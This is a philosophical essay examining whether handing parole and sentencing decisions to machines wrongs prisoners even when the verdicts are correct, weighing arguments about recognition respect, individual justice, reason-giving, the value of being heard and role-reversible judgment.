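Dignity most often means the equal worth of every human being. In the tradition that follows Immanuel Kant, this worth is unconditional and comes from people's ability to govern themselves, so nobody can lose it. That seems to conflict with the common view that concentration camps robbed prisoners of their dignity. Sharkey takes this puzzle from the philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt. The usual solution is that the word has several meanings. The guards could not reduce the prisoners' worth, but they refused to honour it, and they destroyed the prisoners' standing and self-respect, which we also call dignity. Similarly, a parole machine could not reduce a prisoner's worth and could at most fail to honour it.

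Dignity can also mean rank. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that modern societies try to give everybody some of the respect they once reserved for nobles. Pop suggested in her post for the Red Cross that, on this view, someone could object to being killed by a machine because a machine is a lesser entity, although campaigners don't argue this way. The objection fits the parole machine poorly because, by step two, the machine judges better than the panel. A prisoner who considers it a lesser entity needs to explain in what respect it is lesser.

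Respecting a person's dignity can also mean not treating them as a mere object, or merely as a means to other people's ends. A parole board that kept a man in prison because the laundry needed his labour would violate his dignity in this sense, whether or not it used a computer. A machine that refused him parole because he was still dangerous would not obviously violate it, since it would have applied a reasonable standard to facts about him. If he still feels treated as an object, his complaint must be that nobody at any point regarded him as a person.

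Darwall's article *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977) helps make that complaint precise. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's merits. It comes in degrees, people can earn or lose it, and nobody can demand it simply for being a person. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat him. A tennis player who cheats may lose our appraisal respect, but he keeps his full claim to recognition respect.

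A parole hearing involves both appraisal and recognition. When the panel asks whether the prisoner has reformed, it is appraising him, and it may think little of him. It owes him recognition whatever it concludes, which is why a refusal need not be disrespectful. A machine with good data could probably appraise him, as steps two and three assume, so the defence of human judgment has to rest on recognition.

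### Susienka's argument

Susienka uses Darwall's idea to explain what is missing when a machine decides. She focuses on people such as judges and doctors, who already have duties to the particular person before them and usually have time to think. We can set out her argument about the decision-subject in six steps.

1. Because of their roles, a judge has duties of justice and respect to each defendant, and a doctor has duties of care to each patient.
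2. When a decision within such a role cuts to the core of someone's life, recognition respect requires a moral agent to bear its moral weight. The agent must endorse the judgment as his own, for this particular person, knowing what it will mean for that person's life.
3. A machine can't bear moral weight. It can predict an outcome or propose a sentence, but it can't take responsibility for applying either to someone.
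4. A person who merely reports the machine's output doesn't bear the weight either, because he hasn't made the judgment his own.
5. So when a machine makes such a decision, nobody bears its weight, and the decision-subject does not receive the recognition respect that others owe him.
6. None of these steps assumes a mistake, so the conclusion holds even when the machine's verdict is right.

The last step distinguishes her argument from the common worry that nobody will be accountable when a machine makes a mistake. An insurance scheme might settle who pays for the mistakes, but it would do nothing for someone who was given the correct sentence by a machine instead of a person.

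Most of the argument depends on the second step. Suppose a judge has studied the file and knows that the right sentence is life, but pronounces it without looking up from a crossword. An appeal court would have no reason to change the sentence, but the judge has still wronged the defendant. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about another person "ought not leave us cold". If the example is convincing, judges owe people something besides the right decision. It doesn't yet show that a machine would wrong anybody, because the judge withheld attention he could have given, and a machine has none to withhold.

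Susienka supports the third step by listing what machines lack, including self-consciousness, emotion and the vulnerability that people share. Whether a future machine could acquire these things, or would need them, is a separate question. The fourth step allows a judge to adopt the machine's ruling as his own after reading it and thinking it through, though Susienka doubts that many judges would resist the pressure simply to agree.

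### Whether dignity is too vague

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin wrote in 2003 that medical ethics could drop the word dignity "without any loss of content". Five years later the psychologist Steven Pinker called it "a squishy, subjective notion". Sharkey, who quotes them both, adds that some people see a right to euthanasia as an expression of human dignity and others see it as an affront to it. If both sides can appeal to dignity equally well, their conclusions must depend on some other idea.

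Susienka's argument doesn't need the word "dignity", which appears in none of the six steps above. The steps rely on recognition respect and on bearing moral weight, which a critic can dispute directly. Complaints about dignity can also be quite specific. Sharkey describes a study in which Nora Jacobson interviewed people marginalized by poor health or low social status, along with people who worked with them. They described contempt, exclusion from places and groups, and being treated as if they had no value. A legislator who struggles to define dignity could still easily recognize such treatment.

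However, "bearing moral weight" is also vague. It could mean that the judge feels how serious the decision is, or that he has taken responsibility for it and has to answer for it. Susienka seems to want both, since she writes of an emotionally complicated state of bearing witness and also of taking up responsibility. But a person can have one without the other. A psychopathic judge might take responsibility for every sentence he passes and feel nothing, while a kind clerk who only delivers the letters might feel a great deal about decisions he isn't responsible for.

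### Who insults the prisoner?

A landslide that buries a house doesn't insult the family inside. If a parole machine is no more a moral agent than a landslide, it can't insult a prisoner, and any insult must come from the people who deploy it. Closer To Truth's *Non-conscious on conscious violence* argues that a system without consciousness does not necessarily violate human dignity even when it kills someone. The people who deploy a parole machine may also have excellent motives, perhaps because the legislature learned how many prisoners the panel had wrongly kept in prison.

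Susienka can accept nearly all of this, because her complaint is about people who hand over a duty. If a man promises to visit his dying aunt but sends a courier with flowers, the man has slighted her, not the courier. *What we owe to decision-subjects* similarly argues that decision-makers owe consideration to the people they judge, and that they sometimes violate this duty by using an automated system.

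People may delegate many duties without slighting anybody. Parents must see that their children eat lunch, but they do nothing wrong by leaving the cooking to a school canteen. Whether a parole board may leave its decisions to a machine depends on what it owes the prisoner. A machine can meet the board's duty if he is owed only a sound decision, but not if he is owed someone's own judgment of his case, however good the legislature's motives were.

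Heyns took the reluctance of legal systems to try people in their absence as a sign that contact between persons matters when the stakes are high. This is weak support, because an absent defendant also can't correct the evidence against him, which makes mistakes more likely. The case of the judge with the crossword is better support, since he makes no mistake, and it suggests that at least part of the duty is like the visit.

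How the state uses the machine still matters. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, Kahn leaves open whether autonomous weapons could meet a standard of basic respect under some conditions. The same could be true of parole decisions made by machine. A state could send an official to tell each prisoner the result in person and explain why the state trusts the machine. This would not satisfy Susienka, since the official would be reporting a judgment he hadn't made, but it would be much better than sending a form letter.

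### Judges who bear no weight

Human judges may not feel much of the burden of their decisions either. A magistrate who sentences forty people in a morning can't dwell on what each sentence will do to the person. The Louisiana board's on-the-spot rulings also leave little time for reflection. Replacing a panel with a machine doesn't deprive a prisoner of recognition if the panel gave him none.

An indifferent judge fails in a duty, and the prisoner can hold this against him, whereas it makes no sense to reproach a machine for indifference. But this difference is not much comfort to the prisoner, because a claim to respect leaves him better off only if he has some prospect of receiving it.

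Susienka gives a better answer by agreeing that such judges fail the people in front of them. She writes that recognition is missing whenever the burden of judging is spread so thinly that nobody acknowledges carrying it. She would rather improve human institutions than give up on them because of their faults. Her criticism therefore applies to many courts today as well as to the machines that might replace them.

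This makes the right she defends expensive, because having a human decide isn't enough to honour it. A government would also have to pay for enough board members to give every case serious thought, and choose members willing to do so. If it won't, respect is little reason to prefer the board to the machine.

The objection also suggests that bearing the moral weight of a decision is not mainly a feeling. If it were, the right would protect something that board members could fake and prisoners could never check. More plausibly, a person bears that weight by attending to the case, deciding it and standing behind the result. The prisoner has a claim to that work, not to the feeling that usually comes with it, though we might worry about people who do the work and feel nothing.

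### Choosing the worse judge

Once the machine makes fewer mistakes than the panel, a prisoner can use the argument from respect against the panel. In the earlier example of 100 prisoners, at least 20 are still in prison after the first hearing only because the state preferred a panel. Any of them could object that a state taking him seriously would have used the more accurate judge, and that he would rather go home than be recognized by a human being who sends him back to his cell.

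But choosing a less accurate procedure is not always disrespectful. It depends on the reason. A state could judge prisoners' progress better if it recorded every conversation they had with their families, but few people would accuse it of contempt for declining to. It is protecting something that belongs to the prisoners. A state that keeps the panel for Susienka's reasons can also say this, but not one that keeps it because seats on the board make useful political favours.

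This reply works only if the prisoner wants what the state is protecting. He may care more about his liberty than about recognition, and it is hard for the state to claim to respect him while overruling him on that point. The obvious solution is to let him choose, which Susienka would allow. If he picks the panel knowing how often it errs, he can't later complain that using a panel was an insult.

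Letting prisoners choose their judge does not fully answer the objection, because some errors harm other people. The future victims of wrongly released prisoners have no say in the choice. Whether respect can justify extra errors depends partly on how many there are, but respect already gives us reasons to use the machine as well as reasons to use the panel.

### From parole to parking fines

Susienka's argument clearly covers the parole example, because the decision concerns a man's liberty and the panel members have duties to him through their role. The argument is most persuasive at step one, where replacing the panel deprives the prisoner of recognition without making the decision more accurate. From step two onwards, a defender who relies on it has to weigh the lost recognition against the panel's additional errors.

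The argument is also more persuasive for refusals than for releases. Susienka's examples are a person sentenced to life in prison and a person denied cover for treatment that would save his life. A prisoner whom the machine releases is unlikely to feel he has missed anything by not having a human decide. A state might therefore let the machine release people but require a human panel to decide before keeping anyone in prison. But Susienka notes that judges owe victims justice and respect too. A woman whose son was murdered may want a person to have made the decision to release the murderer, even if she accepts that the decision is right.

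The second step of the argument isn't specific to machines, so the argument may reach further than its supporters expect. If a statute denies parole to everyone convicted of a certain crime, legislators have endorsed the rule, but nobody has endorsed its effect on a particular prisoner. The letter Calvin Alexander received about his ineligibility would have been no more personal if a clerk had added up his score by hand. Anyone who accepts Susienka's argument should probably also object to mandatory sentences, or else explain how legislators can bear responsibility for a rule's effects on people they never met when officials who deploy a machine cannot.

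The argument applies less well to war, where this debate began. Lives are at stake, but a soldier does not owe his enemy a duty of care like the one a doctor owes a patient, so the first step of the argument does not apply. An opponent of autonomous weapons has to defend the broader claim that whoever takes a life must bear the weight of doing so, whatever their relationship to the person killed.

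Susienka expects the protected decisions to be those about liberty, health and relationships, and she leaves the exact boundary to public discussion. In medicine, her argument would cover a decision to withdraw treatment but probably not the reading of a scan, which gives the doctor information without settling what to do. In welfare, a ruling on how many hours of home care a disabled person receives could affect that person's health enough to qualify, whereas calculating a pension from a record of contributions is mostly arithmetic. Hiring is a doubtful case because, although failing to find work can ruin a life, an employer has no established relationship with most applicants. Her argument applies more clearly to the dismissal of someone who has worked for the firm for twenty years.

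The argument doesn't apply to a parking fine. The sum is small, the official who issues it has no special relationship with the driver, and nobody needs to reflect on what it will mean for her life. A camera that fines her correctly doesn't deny her respect, provided that she can challenge a mistake. But if she can't pay, the penalties mount and the authorities want to jail her, the decision is about her liberty, and a judge should make it even if the case is still classed as a parking matter.

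## Individual consideration and the duty to give reasons

A prisoner refused parole by the machine could complain, even if the refusal was correct, that the machine treated him as a member of some group instead of judging his case on its own merits, and that nobody has justified the refusal to him. Most people who complain in these terms probably also suspect a mistake. *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments on how people judge the justice of automated decisions, in which participants' worries included arbitrariness, generalization and indignity. Someone who dislikes generalization may mean that it produces errors or that it would be wrong even if it didn't, and only the latter objection passes the fixed-verdict test.

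### A case on its own merits

Binns, a computer scientist, later defended the first complaint on philosophical grounds. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (2022) he argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice, the ideal of assessing each case on its own merits without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He distinguishes this ideal from consistency, which requires judges to treat like cases alike, and from fairness between groups, which forbids discrimination by race or sex. German lawyers call individual justice *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that nobody can make correct general statements about some things, including human behaviour.

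Individual justice differs from what computer scientists call individual fairness, though the two are easily confused. To achieve individual fairness, a college might define a measure of how similar any two applicants are in the respects that matter for study, then require its admissions model to give similar applicants similar results. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that such a model still generalizes. It gives applicants with the same recorded features the same result, based on how earlier people with those features turned out. Individual justice would require someone to look at the applicant afresh and consider facts and kinds of reasoning that nobody had planned for. A model that turns a fixed list of inputs into a yes or a no can't do this, however accurate it is.

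People can't meet the strict version of this ideal either. A panel member who set aside everything she had learned from earlier prisoners wouldn't know what remorse looks like, or how often people who promise to give up drinking succeed. In a more reasonable version, the judge must be ready to consider any relevant fact, including one that no rule or earlier case mentions.

But this version doesn't obviously exclude machines. Binns was writing about models that accept a limited range of inputs, but the imagined parole machine uses the whole file and all the testimony. If the prisoner explains that he broke his earlier parole by missing appointments while he nursed his dying father, the machine can take that into account. On Huq's view, the way to fix a limited range of inputs is to build a better machine. At step three the machine also recognizes mitigating facts that nobody foresaw. If only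 a human can do individual justice even then, the reason can't be that the machine overlooks something.

### The price in consistency

Suppose two prisoners with identical records have similar stories about a dying parent. One tells his story well and the panel releases him, while the other mumbles and stays in prison. *Forks Over Knives* (2020) quotes the legal scholar Peter Cane's view that "law never requires a judge to sacrifice 'justice' on the altar of consistency". The paper also lists benefits of consistency. People can predict how the law will treat them and plan accordingly, and when several judges separately reach the same result, their agreement is some evidence that they are right. The second prisoner could also object that he is still in prison because he told his story badly.

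Some of this conflict is only apparent. As Binns notes, the instruction to treat like cases alike doesn't specify which likenesses matter. Suppose two men have each completed two courses, but one man's prison offered twenty and the other's offered only those two. The men are alike in the number of courses completed but not in effort. A panel that gives the second man credit for taking everything available has noticed a difference that should count for everyone in a badly funded prison. A good individual judgment therefore gives other people in the same position a claim to the same treatment. The next panel may never hear about that judgment, whereas a single machine could apply the lesson to every later case.

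Binns also warns that institutions may apply human judgment unevenly, so that only some people get individual justice. If a state gave human hearings only to prisoners who knew how to request them, most would probably go to prisoners with lawyers.

### What a statistic tells us about a person

Susienka makes the stronger claim against machines that we can learn nothing about an individual from statistics. Parole boards began using statistics long before computers. The philosopher Renée Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, describes a method from Chicago in 1933 that sorted prisoners into nine rough groups by factors such as marital status, work history and earlier arrests. The board could then see how often past members of a prisoner's group had been arrested again. A rate of 60 percent wouldn't describe anything this prisoner had done. The group might have contained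 sixty men bound to offend again and forty who never would, and he could have been either kind.

Taken literally, though, Susienka's claim is too strong. A patient who learns that nine in ten people with her condition recover learns something about her own prospects. If we could learn nothing about individuals from statistics, we could learn nothing about them from experience either. When a panel member decides that a prisoner is sincere, she compares his manner with that of people she has met before, some of whom deceived her. Her sample is smaller than the database, and nobody has checked how she weighs it.

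*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, a study of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, suggests how far human judges generalize. The magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then decided whether to release the defendant on a personal bond or require cash bail. The study modeled each magistrate's rulings with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about facts such as age and previous warrants. For 17 of the 21, a tree with at most five questions per defendant matched at least 85 percent of the rulings. Age, which defendants cannot change, was an important predictor for every magistrate.

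These figures overstate the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had first removed about 18 percent of the cases, which none of their good models could predict. A tree can also match a magistrate's rulings even if he reasoned differently. But the results make it hard to believe that the magistrates considered every defendant's case afresh. They weren't very consistent either. In closely matched cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76 percent of the time, while different magistrates agreed only about 55 percent of the time. For one pair of magistrates, the models predicted opposite rulings in 94 percent of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

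The cases that the researchers removed reflect better on the magistrates. The researchers checked the records of 100 of these cases and found in every one either a clerical error or a relevant fact missing from the database. For example, two defendants faced the same class of charge for assaulting a family member, but only one got a personal bond, because the other's attack had been much more violent. Magistrates apparently did depart from their usual pattern when something in the case called for it. This is the reasonable version of individual justice, though a machine could have gotten the same facts from a transcript.

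### Paying for what other people did

Susienka's claim is more persuasive as a moral complaint. A prisoner can accept that a statistic is informative and still object that the state is holding him because of what other people did. Jorgensen asks whether this violates a right to be treated as an individual, and what such a right could protect. It can't simply be a right to personalized treatment, since a model with hundreds of variables could tailor its results more finely than any judge.

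One of her examples is Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin into the United States on eight trips. Officers had caught him only on the last trip, so the sentencing court multiplied the amount he was carrying by eight. The appeal court rejected this for lack of specific evidence about the other trips. Prosecutors then estimated the total from the amounts seized from other smugglers at the same airport, and the appeal court sent the case back again because the figures were about drug trafficking in general and not about Shonubi. Judges relied on a generalization here without any machine, and other judges overruled them.

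Jorgensen concludes that the right is a claim to a fair share of the law's burdens and benefits. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and can't do so merely by pointing to good results on average. When some people break the law, that doesn't entitle the state to impose extra costs on others who resemble them. She therefore sets three conditions for using any fact about people as a predictor in criminal law:

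- People must have deliberate control over it.
- The state must be open about using it, so that citizens can plan around it and criticize it.
- If it imposes extra burdens that people can't avoid, the same people must get benefits that outweigh them.

These conditions allow statistics in principle, but they exclude age, sex, race, income and neighbourhood. Louisiana's TIGER score, which mostly counts facts about the past, would fail them. A published system based on conduct in prison would do much better, but it might be less accurate. Jorgensen reports that tools using only facts people cannot change currently outperform tools that add facts they can change.

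Her argument passes the fixed-verdict test. Suppose the state refuses one man parole because he attacked a guard last year, and another because of the neighbourhood he grew up in. Even if both refusals rest on correct forecasts, the second man has a complaint that the first doesn't.

However, this complaint concerns the grounds of the decision, and a panel can use bad grounds too. Board members who distrust a man because of where he grew up violate Jorgensen's conditions as clearly as software would, and they are less likely to record their reason. She also sets aside systems that decide a case on all of its evidence, as the imagined parole machine does, because she thinks they raise very different problems. Her argument supports strict limits on what any judge may hold against a prisoner, but it gives him little reason to insist on a human judge.

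### When a better outcome is not enough

The second complaint was that nobody had justified the refusal. Tasioulas, who defends a right to a human decision, treats justification as one of several things that can be missing even when the outcome is better. In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) he rejects the view, which he thinks is common among computer scientists and economists, that ethics means satisfying as many preferences as possible. He argues instead that there are many values with no common scale for adding them up, that procedures matter as well as outcomes, and that taking part in decisions and worthwhile activities is itself part of a good life. On his view, people can therefore lose something even when a machine gives them everything they wanted.

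Tasioulas contrasts cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient mostly wants the diagnosis to be right and may not care whether a doctor or a program made it. But he thinks that sentencing by a robot judge would sacrifice important values even if the sentences were less biased and less erratic. In his interview with Schmidt Sciences, he asks whether a machine that decided better could also justify its decisions adequately and be answerable for them, and whether those decisions would show the reciprocity and solidarity that are possible when one human judges another.

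Reciprocity concerns the standing of judge and judged as fellow citizens, and it needs a separate argument. Solidarity is a weaker basis for a right. It presumably means that the judge shares the prisoner's human condition and regards his fate as a common concern. That may be a good reason to want human judges, but Tasioulas himself lists solidarity, along with mercy, among the values to which people have no right.

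Like Solove and Matsumi, Tasioulas thinks some choices have no single correct answer. He adds that leaving such choices to people would preserve a valuable kind of freedom. This is convincing for someone choosing between teaching and surgery, but less so for sentencing, where the defendant may spend an extra year in prison because of how the judge uses that freedom. Tasioulas accepts that the demand to treat like cases alike counts against leaving these choices to people, and doubts that either solution is clearly better overall.

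These objections don't refute his point about justification, but it doesn't fit his own example of trial by jury, since a jury usually announces a verdict without giving reasons. If people value juries anyway, it can't be for their explanations. Having a person decide and getting a justification are therefore separate goods, and a defender of human judgment has to say which of them the prisoner has a claim to.

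### Due consideration

Some decision-makers have a duty to explain their decisions, but others may not have one. *What we owe to decision-subjects*, by David Gray Grant, Jeff Behrends and John Basl, notes that American lenders must tell rejected applicants which facts counted most against them, while employers have no such legal duty to people they don't hire. Doctors often can't explain why a diagnostic method works, and patients don't usually feel wronged by that.

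A judge who decides bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him exactly how she decided. Grant, Behrends and Basl think she fails to show him due consideration, which means deciding in a way that responds properly to his moral claims on the process. They divide this duty into parts.

*Evidential consideration* concerns how the judge establishes the facts. In their example, a risk tool rates a defendant as dangerous because of his long record, but his neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and surgeons have since removed it. The tool cannot use this testimony. Ignoring it would be unfair to the defendant even if the tool made fewer mistakes than judges on average. Evidential consideration can also require a judge to set evidence aside, as when an employer must disregard an applicant's race even if it correlates with performance.

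*Practical consideration* concerns what to do once the facts are known. For example, an employer who has promised someone a new post must take that promise into account, but software that picks the strongest applicant might not.

A machine could in principle do both of these things. The paper's worry is that nobody can check whether a sufficiently complicated system does. Software for screening job applicants once learned to favour people named Jared. A system might contain a rule that anyone named Aloysius is a danger to the public, and years of testing might never reveal it because so few people have the name. This is a serious reason for caution now, but the three philosophers concede that better methods of inspection could weaken it.

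*Agential consideration*, by contrast, restricts who may decide. Grant, Behrends and Basl argue that some decisions require a full moral agent to think through the person's claims and take responsibility for the result. Their test case is a court system that builds a perfect model of every juror. After the lawyers have chosen a jury, its members can go home, and their models receive the evidence and produce the verdict the jurors would have reached. The models also use the jurors' rules of inference and decision, so this case keeps more constant than the fixed-verdict test does. They still find the policy objectionable, because no member of the community has taken direct responsibility for convicting the defendant.

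Many readers will share that reaction, but it may have other sources. Perhaps we are really objecting to the jurors abandoning their duty, as the judge with the crossword did. The policy also has almost no benefit, because a perfect copy of a prejudiced juror is just as prejudiced. The objection would be easier to outweigh if the models corrected the jurors' mistakes and freed innocent people. The paper allows for this, since it treats agential consideration as a weighty reason that large enough benefits could override.

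The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh considers responsibility from the point of view of the person affected. In his view, people who decide with the help of AI need to understand what it does, partly because those affected can demand reasons from them. This puts the emphasis on something the prisoner can use, rather than on the judge's state of mind. He can ask a panel a question and see whether it answers, but he can't inspect how carefully it deliberated.

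### Human reasoning is opaque too

John Zerilli and colleagues object that demands like these hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. As Grant, Behrends and Basl summarize the objection, psychologists have found that people lack reliable access to the causes of their own decisions. Some of the earliest evidence came from Michael Gazzaniga's work in the 1970s with patients whose brain hemispheres surgeons had disconnected. When one hemisphere prompted an action for reasons the other couldn't know, patients still confidently explained why they had acted. People can also lie about their motives. A panel's stated reasons might therefore have little to do with why it refused parole, and a critic who rejects opaque machines would have to reject panels as well.

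We may not notice the problem because human decisions feel familiar. Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that people overrate their understanding of human decisions more than their understanding of algorithmic ones, because they assume that other people think as they do. A prisoner may find a panel's refusal easier to understand than a machine's simply because he imagines how he would have reasoned in the panel's place.

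Grant, Behrends and Basl accept much of this. They agree that their arguments about evidence also count against human judges, though perhaps less strongly, and they recommend simple models whose rules anyone can read. Such models often predict about as well as complicated ones. This is a good argument for transparency, but it is awkward for anyone defending the panel, because it favours a published formula over both the panel and the opaque machine. A short formula would also leave out the neurologist's letter.

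The Texas study offers modest evidence that human explanations are informative. Magistrates there must write down their reasons, and these notes helped the researchers explain rulings that their models had failed to predict. But the researchers were looking for explanations and might have accepted any unusual fact as one.

A better reply is that reasons constrain the person who gives them, even if they don't accurately describe her thinking. Suppose a panel member writes that she refused parole because the prisoner had nowhere to live. She may be wrong about her motives, but she has committed herself to treating a lack of housing as a serious obstacle. The prisoner can therefore find a place to live and apply again, and his lawyer can object if she releases someone else in the same position.

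This reply answers the charge of a double standard, but it also strengthens the case for machines. A state could hold a machine to its stated reasons in the same way, and could check thousands of its later rulings for departures from them, which nobody could do with a panel. Opacity is therefore no general reason to prefer human judges. Any general reason to prefer them has to depend on the commitment and on whether a machine can make one.

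### One refusal of parole

Suppose the machine refuses the prisoner who missed his appointments while nursing his father. He might ask for a causal explanation, a justification, or a person who takes responsibility for the justification. The machine's chances of meeting the request are different for each.

A causal explanation identifies what led to the refusal. A technician could run the case again without the old violation, then with a different home address, and see whether the ruling changed. With a complicated system, a few such tests would explain the ruling only partly. But nobody can rerun a panel. Its members can only guess what they would have done if the file had been different, and they guess after committing to a result. The machine can probably supply a better causal explanation than the panel can.

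A complete causal explanation of a decision may still not justify it. If the prisoner learns that the machine would have released him had he been four years older, he knows that his age made the difference but not why it should. A justification would give him reasons that support the refusal. Someone offering one might concede that his father's illness excused the missed appointments, but point out that he hid from his parole officer for eight months after the funeral and has no plan for avoiding a similar collapse. He could dispute this, perhaps by explaining that he was sleeping in his car during those months and had no address to give.

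Tasioulas doubted in 2022 that a judicial algorithm could offer a defendant intelligible reasons for imprisoning him, because machine learning works so differently from ordinary human reasoning. This is less of a problem now that language models can write reasons anyone can follow. Posner raised a harder question, which is whether the written reasons produced the ruling. If the machine actually refused the prisoner because of his home address, the paragraph about the eight months hides the real reason, however sensible it sounds. The technician can test for this by deleting the eight months from the file and checking whether the refusal disappears. At step three we can assume that it does, and that the machine would also change its ruling if the prisoner had a good enough reply. On those assumptions, the machine can also justify its ruling.

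But the prisoner may also want to know who thinks that eight bad months outweigh a decade of good behaviour. A panel member can reply that she does. She has then committed herself to that view, and will have something to apologize for if she later decides it was unfair. A machine can print the same reply, but according to both Susienka and Grant, Behrends and Basl, that would not amount to taking responsibility, because the machine is not a moral agent. If they are right, a machine can't supply the third thing.

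Officials could try to justify the machine's refusals themselves. The minister who bought the machine can answer for that choice by citing its record, but the record doesn't explain why the machine refused this prisoner. The state might instead appoint someone to study each refusal and defend it to the prisoner in person. If she can overturn refusals she finds indefensible, she is deciding those cases herself, so the prisoner gets a human decision. If she can't, Susienka's objection to officials who merely report a ruling applies to her too.

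A jury offers the opposite combination, since its members take responsibility for a verdict but don't explain it. Someone choosing between a jury and the machine might reasonably care more about reasons while he can still appeal or apply again, because they show him what to contest or change. Once the decision is final, reasons are less useful to him, and it may matter more that somebody was willing to take responsibility for it.

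## Being heard, and being judged by an equal

A parole hearing lets the prisoner speak before anyone has decided his case. This is useful when he knows something that isn't in his file, but many legal theorists think a hearing is worth having even when nothing he says will change the result. If they are right, a more accurate decision would not make up for losing the hearing. That doesn't show that the listener has to be human, and the best argument for a human listener has more to do with equality than with listening.

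### What a hearing is worth

In the 1970s the American legal philosopher Robert Summers wrote of "process values", the qualities that make a legal procedure good apart from its results, such as letting people take part and treating them humanely. A court that gagged a guilty man before convicting him would do badly on both, even though it reached the right verdict.

Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made a similar point about due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He wrote in 1976 that the Supreme Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedural protections. On that view, a state could abolish any hearing that cost more than the mistakes it prevented. Mashaw's alternative, the dignitary theory of due process, also counts the effect on a person's dignity. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq quotes Mashaw's argument that people need to explain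 and justify their actions, and that losing the opportunity to do so denies their self-worth.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) discusses Lon Fuller's idea that courts differ from other ways of ordering society because the affected person can present evidence and arguments for a decision in his favour. Fuller thought that a procedure that made this participation meaningless would no longer be adjudication. The paper also discusses Jeremy Waldron's related idea that legal procedure respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them.

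All of these theories describe something the prisoner should be able to do but leave open who has to listen. Fuller's comes closest to excluding machines. Chen and colleagues infer from it that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines can't respond to reasons. But the imagined parole machine does respond to the prisoner's reasons, so explaining himself can affect its decision.

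### Huq's doubts about taking part

Huq denies that an interest in taking part can justify a right to a human decision. He treats existing law as a rough guide to how much weight an interest deserves. The clearest sign of a right to take part for its own sake is the American defendant's right to conduct his own defence, which courts protect even if it gets him no better result. But most defendants have a lawyer speak for them, and those who represent themselves must follow strict rules. Huq concludes that the law protects the defendant's choice of representative, not his personal involvement.

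This doesn't settle who should judge. A defendant who speaks through a lawyer has still put his case to a judge, much as someone who dictates a letter has still written to its recipient. We could let people have others speak for them and still object to the state using a machine to hear their cases.

Huq's point about dignity is stronger. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may go through someone's failings in public, decide the matter in minutes and perhaps dislike him. A machine doesn't judge him in this personal way, so Huq thinks it may protect his dignity better. A prisoner who has to describe his worst act to three board members in front of an audience might well agree. A criminal court can also be as baffling as any algorithm to a defendant with no legal training.

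These are faults of particular hearings, and a state could correct many of them by hearing cases in private and giving each one more time. But Huq is right that nobody can assume a human hearing is more dignified than a machine's decision. Anyone who defends human judgment by appealing to the experience of being heard has to compare real hearings with real machines, and in some places the machine will do better.

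Huq concedes that he may have no complete answer to the version of the argument made by the legal theorist T.R.S. Allan. Allan connects participation with the moral responsibility of an equal citizen, and holds that the law's claim to a citizen's allegiance depends on it. Huq doesn't find this compelling, but he offers no full theory of legitimacy against it. Pointing to humiliating hearings doesn't refute Allan's claim, because the claim is about the citizen's standing and not about how a hearing feels.

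### Trading places with the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make an argument about standing that requires a human judge. They base their defence of human judgment on democratic equality because they expect the argument from error detection to weaken as machines improve.

In a democracy, citizens are supposed to govern one another as equals, but a judge has power over the defendant that he doesn't have over her. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this is compatible with equality only if the two could in principle change places. The judge must live under the same law, so that if someone accuses her, she becomes the defendant and somebody else judges her. This gives judging what they call a "there but for the grace of god" dynamic. It also makes the verdict a form of self-rule, because it comes from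 someone bound by the law she applies. A machine that sends people to prison can't change places with them, since it has no liberty to lose and no court will put it on trial, so they can never hold the same power over it.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. Jurors hold power for a single trial and then live under the law they have applied. Any of them could be a defendant next year, with the present defendant's neighbours on the jury. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this possible reversal of roles explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons for keeping it, though they don't claim that juries came about mainly for this reason. It may also explain why people tolerate verdicts without reasons, since an unexplained verdict is easier to accept from people who might have to accept one themselves.

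Suppose a foreign government lends a small country its best judges, who decide every case correctly but have immunity from the country's courts. The citizens could object to these judges without finding a mistake in any ruling, so the objection passes the fixed-verdict test. It also applies to human judges as well as to machines. But much of the objection would disappear if the citizens had invited the judges and could send them home, so control over the people who judge may matter as much as whether those people could ever face trial.

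### Liability and likelihood

Few judges will ever stand trial for the kinds of crime they sentence people for. A judge who went from a good law school to a large firm and then to the bench is very unlikely to be charged with robbing a petrol station. If role reversibility required a realistic chance of changing places, most courts and parole boards would fail the test.

Defenders can reply that judges need to be subject to the law, however unlikely they are to break it. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson ask that judges be "susceptible" to the impact of decisions, which a judge can be without ever expecting to face one. According to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, their analysis draws on classic writing about the rule of law. That tradition is chiefly concerned with exemptions from the law. A king whom no court may try has a different status from his subjects, even if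 he never breaks a law. The former law student on the bench has no such status, because she can go to prison like anyone else if she robs a petrol station.

The reply preserves the principle but weakens the part about the grace of God. A judge who can't imagine ever being accused won't feel that she could have been the defendant, whatever her legal position. If fellow feeling does change some judges' decisions, that is a difference in outcomes, which the fixed-verdict test excludes. The remaining claim is about status, that anyone who has power over a citizen under a law should also be bound by that law.

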